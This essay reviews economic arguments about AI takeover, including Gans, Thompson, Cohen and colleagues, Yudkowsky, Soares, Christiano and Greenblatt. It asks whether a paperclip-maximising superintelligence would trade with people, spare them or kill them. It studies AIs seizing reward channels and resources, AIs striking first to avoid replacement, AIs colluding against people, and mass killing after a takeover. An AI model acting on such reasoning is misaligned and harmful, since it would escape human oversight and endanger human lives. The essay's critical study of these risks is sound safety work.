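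Up to this point in Gans's paper, an AI can become stronger just by using resources. He then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. His reason is that specialists learn faster. A paperclip AI might build one specialist to research ways of turning wood products into metal, and another to attack buildings and convert them into metal.

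Gans says a control problem exists when a creator switches on an AI that has different interests, is more powerful than the creator, and wants more than the creator and everyone weaker own combined. People have this problem with a paperclip AI, and he argues that the paperclip AI would have the same problem with a power specialist.

The specialist would want only power, so it would put every resource it could get into gaining more. It would soon become stronger than the paperclip AI and take its steel as well. Making the specialist hand over whatever it didn't need wouldn't help, because it would need everything. The paperclip AI would end up making no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on (Proposition 3). Gans adds that the same reasoning applies to a paperclip AI that already has some power, provided the specialist would go on to take everything.

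The paperclip AI can safely switch on a research specialist because the specialist has no power and the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The research specialist won't switch on a power specialist, for the same reason the paperclip AI won't.

One objection is that the paperclip AI could build a helper that also wants paperclips. Gans accepts that there is no control problem when interests match. He cites a model in which an AI lets people keep its off switch because it wants what they want and they may know something it doesn't. People find it hard to give an AI their goals because they can't write them down exactly, but "make paperclips" is much simpler, and an AI can copy its own software.

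Gans considers a similar idea, a helper whose goal is to supply the paperclip AI with resources. He argues that this helper could never be sure its job was over. Because being switched off is irreversible, it would stay on and gather more power in case it was needed, using resources that the paperclip AI would otherwise use for paperclips. This worry seems reasonable for a helper that serves another AI, but it is less convincing for one whose own goal is to make paperclips, because that helper would gather power only as long as doing so led to more paperclips.

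Proposition 3 also treats it as certain that the specialist would return nothing. Suppose the paperclip AI can make 1,000 paperclips by honest trade. It could instead switch on a specialist that will either stay loyal and bring in enough steel for a million paperclips, or betray it and leave it with none. An AI that maximises the expected number of paperclips would take the risk if the chance of loyalty were above 0.1%. Only an AI with steeply diminishing returns from extra paperclips would be as cautious as Gans expects.

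The most important exception, which Gans concedes, is an AI that could improve itself as a single system and commit its future self to its original goal. Such an AI wouldn't need a separate helper, so Proposition 2 would apply again and the danger would return. Gans says his paper can't settle whether an AI could do this, and recommends that researchers concentrate on the question.

A single current language model can write software, negotiate and look for security flaws, which is evidence against the assumption that each skill needs its own AI. Current models don't show that an AI could retrain itself without changing its goal. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to take great care to preserve its goal, but it could still fail.

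Even if Gans's assumptions hold, the paperclip AI has to understand the danger. His AI is a superintelligence that sees all the implications of improving itself, but a less capable AI could switch on a power specialist by mistake, just as its makers switched on a paperclip maximiser. People could also build the power specialist themselves. *AI and the paperclip problem* (Gans, 2018), a plain-language version of the argument, suggests that this is the greater risk.

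If the paperclip AI holds back, it has to buy its steel, and Gans concludes that its existence can't make humans worse off. That may be true of humanity as a whole, since nobody has to sell. But an AI that buys huge amounts of steel and land raises their prices, and people who own neither could become unable to afford food. Trade also doesn't protect third parties, such as a smelter's neighbours, who breathe its fumes whether or not they sold the AI anything.

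### Making the AI pay for harm

Economists call harm to third parties an externality, and their usual remedy is to make whoever causes it pay. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, propose doing this to AIs. Before each step:

1. Every agent reports how much it would value each possible combination of actions.
2. A central mechanism picks the combination with the highest total value.
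3. It charges each agent the amount by which that agent's participation made the others worse off.

This is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. A simple case is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

Suppose an AI wants to make a batch of paperclips worth 100 to it, and three neighbours value stopping it at 30, 40 and 50. Their total is 120, so the mechanism stops the batch. If the batch were worth 150 to the AI, the mechanism would allow it and charge the AI 120, which equals the harm to the neighbours. The AI can't gain by exaggerating. If it valued the batch at 100 but claimed 1,000, it would pay 120 for something worth only 100 to it.

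Ng and colleagues argue that other agents could stop a paperclip maximiser, because they gain more from stopping it as paperclip production threatens the environment. Ng and colleagues also expect the AI to get less reward from each further batch of paperclips. That wouldn't be true of a real maximiser, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because if the harm keeps growing, the value of stopping production will eventually exceed the value of continuing.

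In the example, however, the neighbours have to pay to be left alone. When the mechanism stops the batch, they pay 10, 20 and 30 because each of them tips the decision against the AI, and the AI pays nothing. If the more valuable batch goes ahead, the AI pays 120 to the mechanism, and the neighbours get nothing unless someone passes it on. Ng and colleagues notice a similar oddity in an example where an owner has to pay to keep something because a buyer wants it. They offer two fixes, but both require the mechanism to subsidise trade.

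The mechanism also prices only the harm that agents foresee. Ng and colleagues describe a treasure at the end of a tunnel, 100 steps away. An agent that looks only 50 steps ahead sees no value in entering the tunnel. Likewise, an AI that doubled its energy use every year could make the Earth catastrophically hot in nine or ten years, but people who looked only five years ahead would bid nothing to prevent it.

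Ng and colleagues tested a related system in a simulation of two oil refineries, which bid for 15,000 pollution permits a day. When each refinery simply offered what a batch of permits was worth to it, the average price was about $750 per permit. The researchers then let the refineries learn how to bid:

| What each refinery tried to do | Average price of a permit |
|---|---|
| Maximise its own profit | about $100 |
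| Maximise their joint profit | $0 |
| Maximise its own profit and minimise the other's | about $550 |

The refineries that maximised joint profit learned to collude without communicating, by observing how many permits each of them held. This isn't very surprising, given their goal. More worryingly, the refineries that maximised only their own profit also learned to pay far less for permits. Even at a price of zero, though, there were only 15,000 permits. A fixed limit on paperclip production, if somebody could enforce it, would be harder for colluding AIs to get around than a charge.

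Ng and colleagues admit that enforcement is the main difficulty. They see no fundamental way to impose the mechanism on powerful AIs "in the wild", outside specially designed online platforms. They also assume that participants compete on roughly equal terms. If there is only one superintelligence and its welfare outweighs everyone else's, production stops only when that AI wants it to. In practice, people can't bid more than they own, so an AI with most of the world's money could outbid them even for what they need to live.

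They also cite a theorem about agents that differ in patience. If the system never settles for one outcome when another would be better for everyone, the most patient agent eventually comes to dominate. A paperclip maximiser that doesn't mind when its paperclips are made could be extremely patient.

### Would a stronger AI hold back anyway?

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, sees patience as something that could protect people. He draws on research about stateless societies, where no authority enforces agreements, and about why powerful rulers sometimes serve the interests of much weaker subjects. His AI wants zinc to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. He considers four situations, each worse for people than the one before:

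1. **People can punish theft.** If punishing the AI costs them less than letting it steal, their threat is credible and the AI buys its zinc.
2. **They can't punish it, but they can leave.** Equally strong AIs control other areas, and people can move some of their production there. The AI takes only part of their zinc so that they stay.
3. **They can't leave.** The AI taxes them instead of taking everything, because people who expect to lose everything have no reason to produce more.
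4. **The AI has only one chance to take anything.** People produce just enough for themselves, which leaves nothing worth stealing, and the AI has to pay in advance for more.

In the first case, an AI could still take a great deal in small amounts. If people would lose 10 to a theft and 15 by punishing it, they don't punish it. They might accept the larger loss to deter the next theft, but Thompson's model of punishment has only one round, so it leaves this out.

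In the second and third cases, the AI compares taking everything now with taking less every year. Suppose it can seize 100 units of zinc this year and then 20 a year from people who have lost the means or the will to produce more. Or it can tax them 40 a year for ever. It prefers the tax if it values next year's zinc at a fraction *δ* of this year's, where

*δ* ≥ (100 − 40) / (100 − 20) = 0.75

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He says the worst outcome would happen only if people could not punish the AI or leave, and the AI was short-sighted. By the same reasoning, a patient AI that enslaved people would feed, educate and heal them whenever this raised their output. This would limit the harm, but it would be a terrible protection to rely on.

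His argument depends on the tax bringing in more each year than the AI would get after seizing everything. That is plausible if people do the producing. But if the AI could put its own machines on the land and get 60 a year, seizing it would bring in more in the first year and every year after. No amount of patience would then protect anyone, and patience could even make things worse, because a patient AI would be more willing to spend years building the machines. Thompson replies that people might still be worth keeping for simple work, but whether they would be depends on the gains from trade.

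Refusing to produce protects only what people haven't made yet. Thompson writes that an AI can't steal what doesn't exist, but iron ore and sunlight already exist. People who move to another AI's territory also leave the mines behind.

Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, though it might harm people through side effects such as pollution, and they could then offer to pay it to stop. This reasoning doesn't fit a paperclip maximiser, which could do without human labour and still want the land under people's cities. An AI that no one could punish might also take the payment and carry on. Thompson partly recognises this problem when he says that enforcing the bargain would have to be cheap.

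### Rivalry among AIs

Thompson's second situation shows how rival AIs could help people by giving them somewhere else to go, but rivals would not help in Gans's jungle. Two equally strong AIs, each stronger than any person, could not rob each other but could rob everyone else. Each might end up with half the world's resources, leaving people with none, so competition would not reduce the harm. People would do better if one of the AIs wanted to protect them, or gained enough from their work to compete for it.

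Rivalry could also make an AI seize resources sooner. Thompson suggests that an AI might have only one chance to take anything because many AIs have tenuous claims to the same resources. Fear of losing territory can have the same effect even if the AI would otherwise be patient. Suppose the AI in the zinc example values next year's zinc at 95% of this year's, but each year there is some chance that a rival will drive it out for good:

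| Chance of losing the territory each year | Value of taxing | Value of seizing everything now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 480 |
| 10% | 276 | 218 |
| 20% | 167 | 163 |
| 30% | 119 | 140 |
| 50% | 76 | 118 |

Seizing everything becomes the better choice once the risk exceeds about 21% a year. Strong rivals may therefore give people some protection if they leave one another's territory alone, but they could remove the reason for restraint if they keep trying to take it.

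AIs might also cooperate instead of competing. Thompson accepts that if they colluded, people would have nowhere to go. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, but they had similar tasks, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how AIs with conflicting goals would behave.

Researchers have begun to study how AIs behave when resources are scarce. *The Energy Society* (2026) puts language-model agents in a simulated economy where reasoning uses energy and an agent shuts down when it runs out. Each day, an agent can attempt a job, donate energy to another agent or stay idle, which uses 10 units. Agents that solve the same job split the reward, and an agent that has shut down can return only if another donates energy to it.

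This is a good way to study whether agents help one another under pressure, but it can't test whether they would rob one another, because the rules don't allow theft. The prompts also tell the agents to survive and maximise their energy, so it isn't evidence for instrumental convergence when they do.

### Competition for every joule

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne are much more pessimistic than Gans or Thompson. Their agent has to work out its goal from a reward that people send when they are satisfied, rather than starting out wanting paperclips. No observation could rule out that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, so the agent has a reason to take control of the reward.

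In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter explain why this would lead to a fight over resources. Their example is an agent rewarded when a camera sees the number 1. Once it controls what the camera sees, it would try to prevent any future interference. More energy can always reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans", just as another recount can always make an AI slightly more certain that it has a million paperclips. People would be competing with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* says they would have none left to grow food.

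Cohen told the news site Motherboard that he would be extremely uncertain what would happen in a world with infinite resources, but that finite resources make competition unavoidable. He said people shouldn't expect to win against something "capable of outfoxing you at every turn". Slashdot's *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity* reposted the interview.

The article in The Conversation explicitly assumes that an agent could gain that much power and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a direct contest. If both are true, markets offer no protection, because nobody could make the agent pay.

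The argument for seizing every joule also depends on how safe it would be to fight. An agent that already had most of the world's energy would gain very little from the rest. Suppose the extra energy would reduce the risk to its camera by one in ten million, while a war would carry a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the camera. The agent would leave people alone unless they were a danger to the camera. If there were a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance that they would one day break it, the agent would attack. Because resources are finite, the agent and people are bound to want some of the same things, but whether it attacks depends on these risks.

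Some researchers, including Turner, also doubt that trained AIs pursue reward at all. Hear This Idea's podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* covers this objection, among others. If these researchers are right, a future AI may not try to control its reward. That wouldn't make a paperclip maximiser any safer, because it would still need steel and energy to make paperclips.

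Thompson differs from Cohen and colleagues most over what the AI would want from people. Thompson's AI wants the zinc people produce, and they would produce less if it robbed them of everything. The agent Cohen and colleagues describe wants energy, so any energy people use to grow food is a loss to it. Thompson's account fits an AI that still depends on human workers. Once machines can do the work, a paperclip maximiser looks more like the agent in Cohen and colleagues' account.

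Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness as a possible safety measure, though they have concerns about it, while Thompson lists it among the conditions for the worst outcome. Both can be right. An AI that cares only about the next hour has no reason to spend years building up power, but if it could already take everything, it would have no reason to leave anything for later.

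## Would it pay the AI to trade with humans or leave them alone?

An AI that is strong enough to take everything might still find that taking what people have isn't worth it. In general, a self-interested AI spares people if

gains from trade + cost of taking + value it puts on people > worth of their resources

A paperclip maximiser would measure both its gains from trading with people and its losses from taking their resources by force in expected paperclips. Both shrink as it gets stronger, and it puts no value on people, so it would probably end up sparing nobody. The outcome is much less certain for an AI that cares about people even slightly, because they need only a tiny part of the resources it could have.

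### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, often say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky answered this claim in a 2024 essay on sunlight. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford to, and that a superintelligence wouldn't leave the gap just because the loss would be small.

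The sunlight reaching the Earth is a small fraction of the Sun's output, but it would provide enough energy to make about 2.6 × 10²⁰ paperclips a year if steelmaking used as much energy as it does today. A maximiser has no reason to give those up just because the rest of the Sun's light would make two billion times as many.

Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought Arnault was a bad example. One pointed out that he has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another objected that people would only be asking the AI to let them keep something they already have, not to give them a gift. A third reader imagined a future AI replying that if it gave humans an Earth, all the earlier AI models would want one too.

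Yudkowsky says he meant the comparison narrowly. Arnault spends money on things he cares about, and at $77 each he could afford fewer than three billion of all the other things he could buy. The objection that humans would only be keeping what they already have is better, but it works only on an agent that recognises ownership, because any other AI would treat the light it leaves for the Earth as light it can't use.

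Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want people alive, it wouldn't need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would sustain everyone. That is less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Growing the food with ordinary crops would take perhaps a hundred times as much light, which is still very little. Because the solar system is so large, sparing people would use only a tiny share of its resources, but that doesn't give the AI a reason to do it.

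Space offers far more energy and matter than the Earth, but the AI can use both, as Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Using the Earth's resources is worthwhile if the AI gains more from them than it uses up in getting them. An AI with only a few machines does have to choose where to send them, but that is a reason to use the Earth first, because the machines start there and can reach ore without a rocket.

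### The price of waiting

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on Soares's essay, argues that sparing people would set the AI back mainly by delaying it at the start. To keep the Earth livable, the AI would have to grow more slowly or move into space sooner, which Christiano guesses would take more like an extra month than an extra year. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach because of the delay.

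They don't show how they arrived at these figures, and the delay depends heavily on how fast the AI could grow in space. Waste heat would reach 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs after energy use had doubled about six times from today, and it would heat the planet to 1,000 kelvin after about 20 doublings. An AI that protected people would therefore have to make some 14 doublings in space that it could otherwise have made on the Earth. Suppose each takes twice as long in space:

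| Energy use on the Earth doubles every | Delay from sparing people |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 4 weeks |
| 1 month | 14 months |
| 1 year | 14 years |

So a delay of less than a month requires either extremely fast growth or an AI that can grow almost as fast in space as on the ground.

Even 14 years is short for a project that lasts billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that fast probes could reach about four billion galaxies. If these slip out of reach at a steady rate over the next ten billion years, the AI loses about a thirtieth of a galaxy by waiting a month and about six galaxies by waiting 14 years. Both are tiny shares of the total, but if each galaxy has a hundred billion stars, like ours, waiting a month still loses more than three billion stars. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't give those up for people it doesn't care about.

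Greenblatt notes that delay would matter more to an impatient AI. He adds that such an AI would have less reason to take over, because much of the benefit would come late, and more reason to accept a deal from people.

An AI loses much more by waiting if it is racing another AI. Suppose two equally large AIs can each double in size every week, and one stops growing for four weeks to protect people. The other is then 16 times as large, and the careful AI's share of the total has fallen from a half to about 6%. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together. But a reader of Soares's essay points out that they could equally agree to divide everything between themselves and leave people out of the negotiations.

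### Hotdogs, buns and horses

The usual argument that trade would protect people is based on comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo made famous. It says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries, each of which wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns:

| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
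|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, and swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. This works because Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make a hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it takes to make one. Both countries gain at any price between those figures, and here the price is two buns per hotdog.

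Freedonia and Sylvania both do better with trade than without it, but Freedonia might do better still by taking Sylvania's land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of work. If its own people could save two hours by farming Sylvania's land themselves, Freedonia would gain more by driving the Sylvanians out. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Europeans and Native Americans, whose labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land they lived on.

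Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that workers earn enough to live on. Suppose a horse eats $10 of hay a day and does work worth $15, then a lorry arrives that does the same work for $6. Nobody will pay more than $6 for the horse's work, so its owner loses at least $4 a day by feeding it. The horse may still have a comparative advantage in some job, but that won't pay for its hay. As Yudkowsky points out, Ricardo's law doesn't keep horses out of the glue factory once cars arrive. People would be in the same position if a machine could do their work on 10 watts, because an AI would give up at most 10 watts for the work of someone who needs 100 to stay alive.

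Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that AI labour could become so valuable that AIs would leave less valuable tasks to people, much as a busy surgeon pays someone to mow the lawn even if she could do it faster herself. The surgeon does this because her hours are limited, but an AI that can copy itself and build more robots doesn't have to stop one job to do another. So people's wages could stay above what they need to live on only while computers and robots were scarce.

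*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a 2024 LessWrong post, criticises the comparison between horses and people underlying this debate. It argues that horses are not a case of Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage failing, because the theory never applied to them. The theory compares trading with being left alone, and a horse can't choose to be left alone. A dictator of England who conquered Portugal might still divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted for them.

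This is a fair correction to the economics, but it doesn't make people safer. Their protection comes from being able to refuse a bad bargain, not from trade itself, and they can refuse only if the AI can't force them to accept.

Unlike horses, people also own things. Someone whose work was worthless could still live on the rent from a field or a mine if the AI respected property. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay doubts that this respect would last between such unequal parties. He asks whether we could run a society that respected dogs' property, and how anyone would stop the dogs from being cheated out of it.

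### Is fighting people too costly?

Salib and Goldstein model conflict between people and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Under present law an AI is its owner's property, and a company has good reason to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first. Their payoffs are:

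| | People attack | People don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI doesn't attack** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, attacking brings in more. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts couldn't enforce a contract in which both sides promised not to attack, because no court would be left after a successful attack. But they can enforce small contracts, such as one in which people give an AI computing power in return for a vaccine design. In the model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 deals each side's total passes 5,000, the most that either could get by attacking. Today's law can't deter an AI that expects its owner to switch it off anyway,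 but the threat of a fine can influence an AI that has property to lose.

The peace in this model is fragile. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting, so war is also a stable outcome. Salib and Goldstein also ignore discounting. They say it would generally just mean that more deals were necessary, but that isn't right if every deal earns the same. If an AI values each deal 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000 to it, and it would rather attack. It prefers peace only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. A small chance at each deal that people will attack has the same effect as discounting, though growing profits from trade would make peace easier to sustain.

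The bigger problem is that the two sides in the model are equally strong. If the AI were sure to win, it would get 5,000 by attacking, no matter what people did. It could also keep using what it took. As in Thompson's zinc example, the gains from trade would never catch up if the AI's own machines got more out of the resources than people did. Salib and Goldstein accept that once people have nothing to offer, the AI's best strategy is again to seize their resources. They note that AIs might trade for resources that they value more than people do, but this would last only until the AIs had acquired those resources.

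They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, for example, have less conflict between the two groups today. Neither group in those cities could easily do without the other or defeat it without risk, so the evidence is more relevant to an AI that is roughly a match for people than to one that is far stronger. Legal rights might keep the peace with a roughly matched AI for a while, which would still be useful if people spent the time finding out what the AI wants.

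A much stronger AI would have little to fear from a war with humans. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep its chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources. Such an AI would not need to leave people alone to avoid a dangerous war, or to kill them to protect itself.

Soares disagrees with the last part. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them all for ever. Carl Shulman, a researcher, replies in the discussion of Soares's essay that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with keeping the person alive. Shulman's answer seems right for an AI that already has plenty of machines, but a weaker AI couldn't spare enough of them to guard everyone. Christiano expects such an AI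 to be more likely to kill on a large scale, because it might have to carry out threats or see no other safe way to win. The danger of losing a war can therefore discourage an AI from starting one, but it also makes the war deadlier if the AI starts it anyway.

Readers argued about this on LessWrong in a discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. One thought that a rogue AI would release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots, because its later plans would be simpler without people in the way. Greenblatt answered that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI could build up control gradually without provoking the resistance that mass killing would cause. His critics pointed out that coup leaders want people to rule over, or at least want to keep foreign customers who might impose sanctions. That is a good reply if the AI no longer needs anyone, but before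 that point, killing most people would also kill the workers who keep its computers running.

### How much would it have to care?

A paperclip maximiser cares about people only as a means, but a real AI might want many things. Christiano estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only about a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods that most of them don't believe in. Even a very slight preference for people to live, or for them to die, could matter more to an AI than anything it gained from their resources. Christiano expects the preferences of AIs to be messy, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make us confident they wouldn't care at all.

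Soares wrote his essay about an AI that is completely indifferent to people, and he complains in the discussion that Christiano has changed the subject. But he also doubts that an AI would care even slightly, because he thinks getting a very capable AI to care about people a tiny bit is almost as hard as getting it to share human values fully. *Niceness is unnatural*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human kindness depends on many details, and that a very different mind that filled them in differently would probably end up with something we wouldn't recognise as kindness. Soares thinks an AI might well care about something resembling humans, and then replace us with a version it liked better. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but would redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

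An AI could also care slightly about people and still be unwilling to give up a small share of its resources to spare them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes describes an AI that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. Killing eight billion people loses it eight billion points, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to spare them. But if it loses more than three billion stars by delaying a month, as in the example above, it would lose about 400 times as much by waiting as by killing everyone.

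Another reader makes the same objection with an example about fruit. If peaches are worth $5 to you and apples 5 cents, you spend all your money on peaches, not 1% of it on apples, unless you want variety. Likewise, an AI might prefer a world with people to the same world without them, but still prefer a world with more computers to either.

Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern, one that makes an AI willing to spend a billionth of its resources however rich it is. He thinks this is fairly natural, since even people who generally judge actions by their total benefit wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critic agrees that this describes humans, but considers it a bad fit for AIs trained by rewarding results.

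The form of an AI's concern for humans therefore matters as much as its strength. An AI that values each human life at a fixed number of paperclips will sacrifice people once enough paperclips are at stake, but one that refuses to kill people for gain won't do so however many stars it could use. Nobody knows whether training would produce either kind of concern in a superintelligence, or which one.

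An AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them alive because someone else does. Greenblatt mentions that aliens the AI met later might pay for human survival. He and Christiano also mention forms of *acausal trade*, in which agents that can never communicate cooperate by predicting what each other would do. Soares accepts that an AI might store records of human brains and sell them to aliens, but he has never found the more exotic versions convincing. It would be unwise to rely on any of this, because it requires both someone elsewhere who would pay for us and an AI that takes such deals seriously.

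### Does everyone die?

Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greenblatt's notes, which appeared while people were debating the book, argue that the second half of the title is too confident. He assumes that AIs have already taken over against their developers' intentions, and estimates how likely human extinction would then be:

| Cause | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
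|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% |
| The takeover itself, or securing power afterwards | 5% |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% |

Overall, he puts the chance of extinction at around 25%. If humanity survived, he would still expect about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll is around half of everyone alive.

These figures depend mostly on a guess about whether the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either from their own preferences or from deals with others. Greenblatt puts the chance of this at about 85%. He also thinks there is a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, so the chance that it exists and works is roughly 70% (85% × 80%). A reader who follows the same reasoning puts the chance of any such motive at no more than 10 to 15%, which lowers the result to about 10% and would mean that most takeovers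 end with nearly everyone dead.

In the earlier discussion of Soares's essay, Greenblatt first estimated a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people if they took over, and later lowered it to about 20%. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. They help show where people disagree, but the percentages deserve little weight.

Some of the argument is about honesty. Before the book came out, Shulman objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that if near-certain death isn't the likely outcome, predicting it is misleading, just as it would be misleading for climate activists to say that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anyone, saying he would count every plausible future for humanity after such a takeover as death, apart from exotic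 possibilities such as aliens restoring people.

This disagreement has a limited effect on what anyone should do. Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about an even chance of killing billions, and he considers the risk unacceptable whether the true figure is 10% or 90%. Greenblatt says much the same about his own estimates.

### Staying alive and staying in charge

None of this implies that the survivors would keep their world. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a very slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter. It could save even more by scanning their brains and running them as computer programs, which he thinks might take only a trillionth of its resources, compared with something under a billionth for preserving the Earth. (He counts this as death if the people concerned wouldn't accept it.)

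People would also have no say in what the AI wanted for them. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay worries about an AI that cares a great deal about a distorted idea of humans and locks them in a "pleasuredome". Another participant fears outcomes worse than death, and objects when people assume that an AI's slight concern for humans could only be good.

Even if an AI respected people's wishes and property, they might end up, in another reader's words, as "pets at best". They could have a lot of freedom in their private lives but no influence over civilisation's direction. For people to keep control, or to get a fair share of what lies beyond the Earth, the AI would have to give up much more than a month's growth.
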